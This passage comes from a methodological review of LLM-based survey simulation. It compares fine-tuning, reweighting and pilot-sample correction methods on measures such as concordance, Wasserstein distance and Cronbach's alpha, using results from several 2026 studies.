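These answers were generated at temperature 0, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the extra spread. The fine-tuned model apparently varied its answers more between personas, but the differences matched the real people less well. In Twin-2K-500, too, fine-tuning reduced recovery of question-specific differences, from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

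The Wasserstein split gives a rough comparison of the gains and losses. Suppose people's answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2. An SD ratio of 0.63 adds 0.20 to the squared distance, and a mean error of 8.6% of the scale adds 0.12, for a total of 0.32. With a ratio of 0.93 and an error of 20.3%, the spread term falls to 0.01 but the mean term rises to 0.66, so the total roughly doubles.

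Gains may also fail to carry over to new material. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in people's departures from the item means in the studies used for training, but only 0.73% in new studies. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning on these studies, explained 1.77% there.

### Scoring several properties together

Two proposals from 2026 report several properties at once, so that a gain in one cannot hide a loss in another. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The study used 74 respondents as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392.

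They gave each person a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus that of the false ones. They then tested the distribution of these scores, the correlation between each person's real and simulated score, and how discernment related to 12 characteristics such as age, education and trust in intuition. For the relationships, they used Lin's concordance coefficient:

concordance = 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

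Unlike an ordinary correlation, concordance falls when one set of values is a squeezed or shifted copy of the other. The earlier simulator that moved every item mean 70% of the way to the middle had a correlation of 1 but a concordance of 0.55.

| Method | Concordance of relationships | Wasserstein distance | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only, all claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
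| Persona only, one claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five example respondents, all claims in one prompt | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five example respondents, one claim per prompt | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, writes out its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

When all the claims were in one prompt, adding five example respondents cut the Wasserstein distance by about two thirds but barely improved the correlation across people. By distance alone, this method looks much better than using a persona with one claim per prompt, but the persona method did better on both other measures.

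One fine-tuned model, shown in the last row, had the best result in all three columns, so the trade-off is not inevitable. But training on the same 36 questions gave it an advantage, and Choi and colleagues ran each fine-tuning method only once. Even with a correlation of 0.37, the model accounts for only about 14% of the differences in discernment. Among conservatives, the concordance dropped to 0.40, although that estimate is very uncertain because the group had only 215 people.

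*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) focuses on the links between answers. One of its measures is Cronbach's alpha, which summarises how strongly answers to related questions correlate. For two questions with equal variance and a correlation of ρ, alpha equals 2ρ/(1 + ρ). In the example about guns and fuel taxes, alpha is 0.33 for people, 0 for separate random draws, and 1 for the simulator with perfectly linked opinions.

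Their method trains one model to predict the distribution of answers to each question and another to complete whole questionnaires, taking earlier answers into account. It then reweights the completed questionnaires until the share choosing each answer matches the first model's predictions. Reweighting whole questionnaires, instead of editing single answers, preserves much of the pattern in each respondent's answers.

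The results below are for questions about personal values from the European Social Survey. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the test countries were not in the training data:

| Method | JSD per question | JSD for combinations of answers | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuned on single questions | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| Fine-tuned on questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
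| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Fine-tuning on single questions cut the JSD per question by more than 80%, but most of the error in alpha remained. The combined method did as well on single questions and reproduced the links between answers far better. Reweighting alone could not have achieved this, because opinions on different subjects remained too closely linked when Bang and colleagues adjusted the distributions of ordinary simulations. The second model in the combined method helps because it learns the links from real questionnaires.

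Huang and colleagues also used simulated answers to choose a product's price and stock, and calculated the profit from the answers of 97 real people. The combined method earned the most, but its lead over fine-tuning in sequence was small enough to be due to chance.

A program can do well on several scores at once by copying. If it returned the complete questionnaires of randomly chosen real people, it would do very well on every column of the last table. It would fail only when the questions or the population were new, so those cases need testing.

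### When a matched distribution is enough

Defenders of these remedies can reply that many users never need to simulate particular individuals. Someone estimating how many people strongly oppose a law needs the right percentage, and it makes no difference which simulated respondent gives which answer. Ahn and colleagues agree that such a study needs only distributional fidelity. On this view, the loss of individual information in the fine-tuned twins doesn't matter for an opinion poll, but the larger error in their averages still does.

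The reply is sound if the match holds for questions and groups without human answers. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning on single questions offers some support. For Qwen, it reduced the JSD from 0.075 to 0.024 on new questions, and from 0.078 to 0.038 when both the questions and the countries were new. However, the new questions came from the same 21-item values scale as the training questions, so this was an easier test than questions on a new subject would be. The Megastudy twins were tested on a wider range of new questions, and fine-tuning made their averages worse.

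The support for semantic-similarity rating is also limited. Maier and colleagues tuned their reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys. They also tried a question about how relevant each product was and got a similarity of 0.81, but they used new reference statements and the same people and products.

A researcher who can afford a small human sample can correct the simulation instead of trusting it. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found that such corrections can give unbiased estimates for a population even though predicting individuals remains hard. In the version that Choi and colleagues used, the corrected average is:

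human pilot average + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average for the pilot group)

The number λ determines how much weight the simulation gets. If the pilot average is 3.4, the two simulated averages are 3.8 and 3.9, and λ is 1, the estimate is 3.4 + (3.8 − 3.9) = 3.3. The simulator's tendency to answer too high cancels out because it affects both simulated averages, and one is subtracted from the other.

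Flattening limits this method too. If every simulated answer is 4, the two simulated averages are equal and the estimate is just the pilot average. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes the general point that a simulator that gives nearly everyone the same answer adds nothing to a corrected estimate, even if its average is right.

With the best λ and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is again the correlation across people. At Peng and colleagues' average r of about 0.2, a pilot of 100 people gives as precise an estimate as a pilot of 104 would without the simulator. Adding random noise to the simulated answers would not help, because it lowers r. Even a user who needs only a population average therefore benefits from a simulator that predicts how people differ.

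Correction can also make a good simulation worse. In Choi and colleagues' data, people's average rating of the true claims was 3.13. Correction moved one poor simulation's average from 3.45 to 3.08, but it also moved an accurate one from 3.13 to 3.07, because the pilot sample had its own sampling error.

A correction for the whole population may not suit every group within it. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) report that one such correction by Krsteski and colleagues reduced bias by 44.7% for non-Hispanic white people but increased it by 58.5% for women. Anyone using simulated answers for a particular group therefore needs human answers from that group to check them against.
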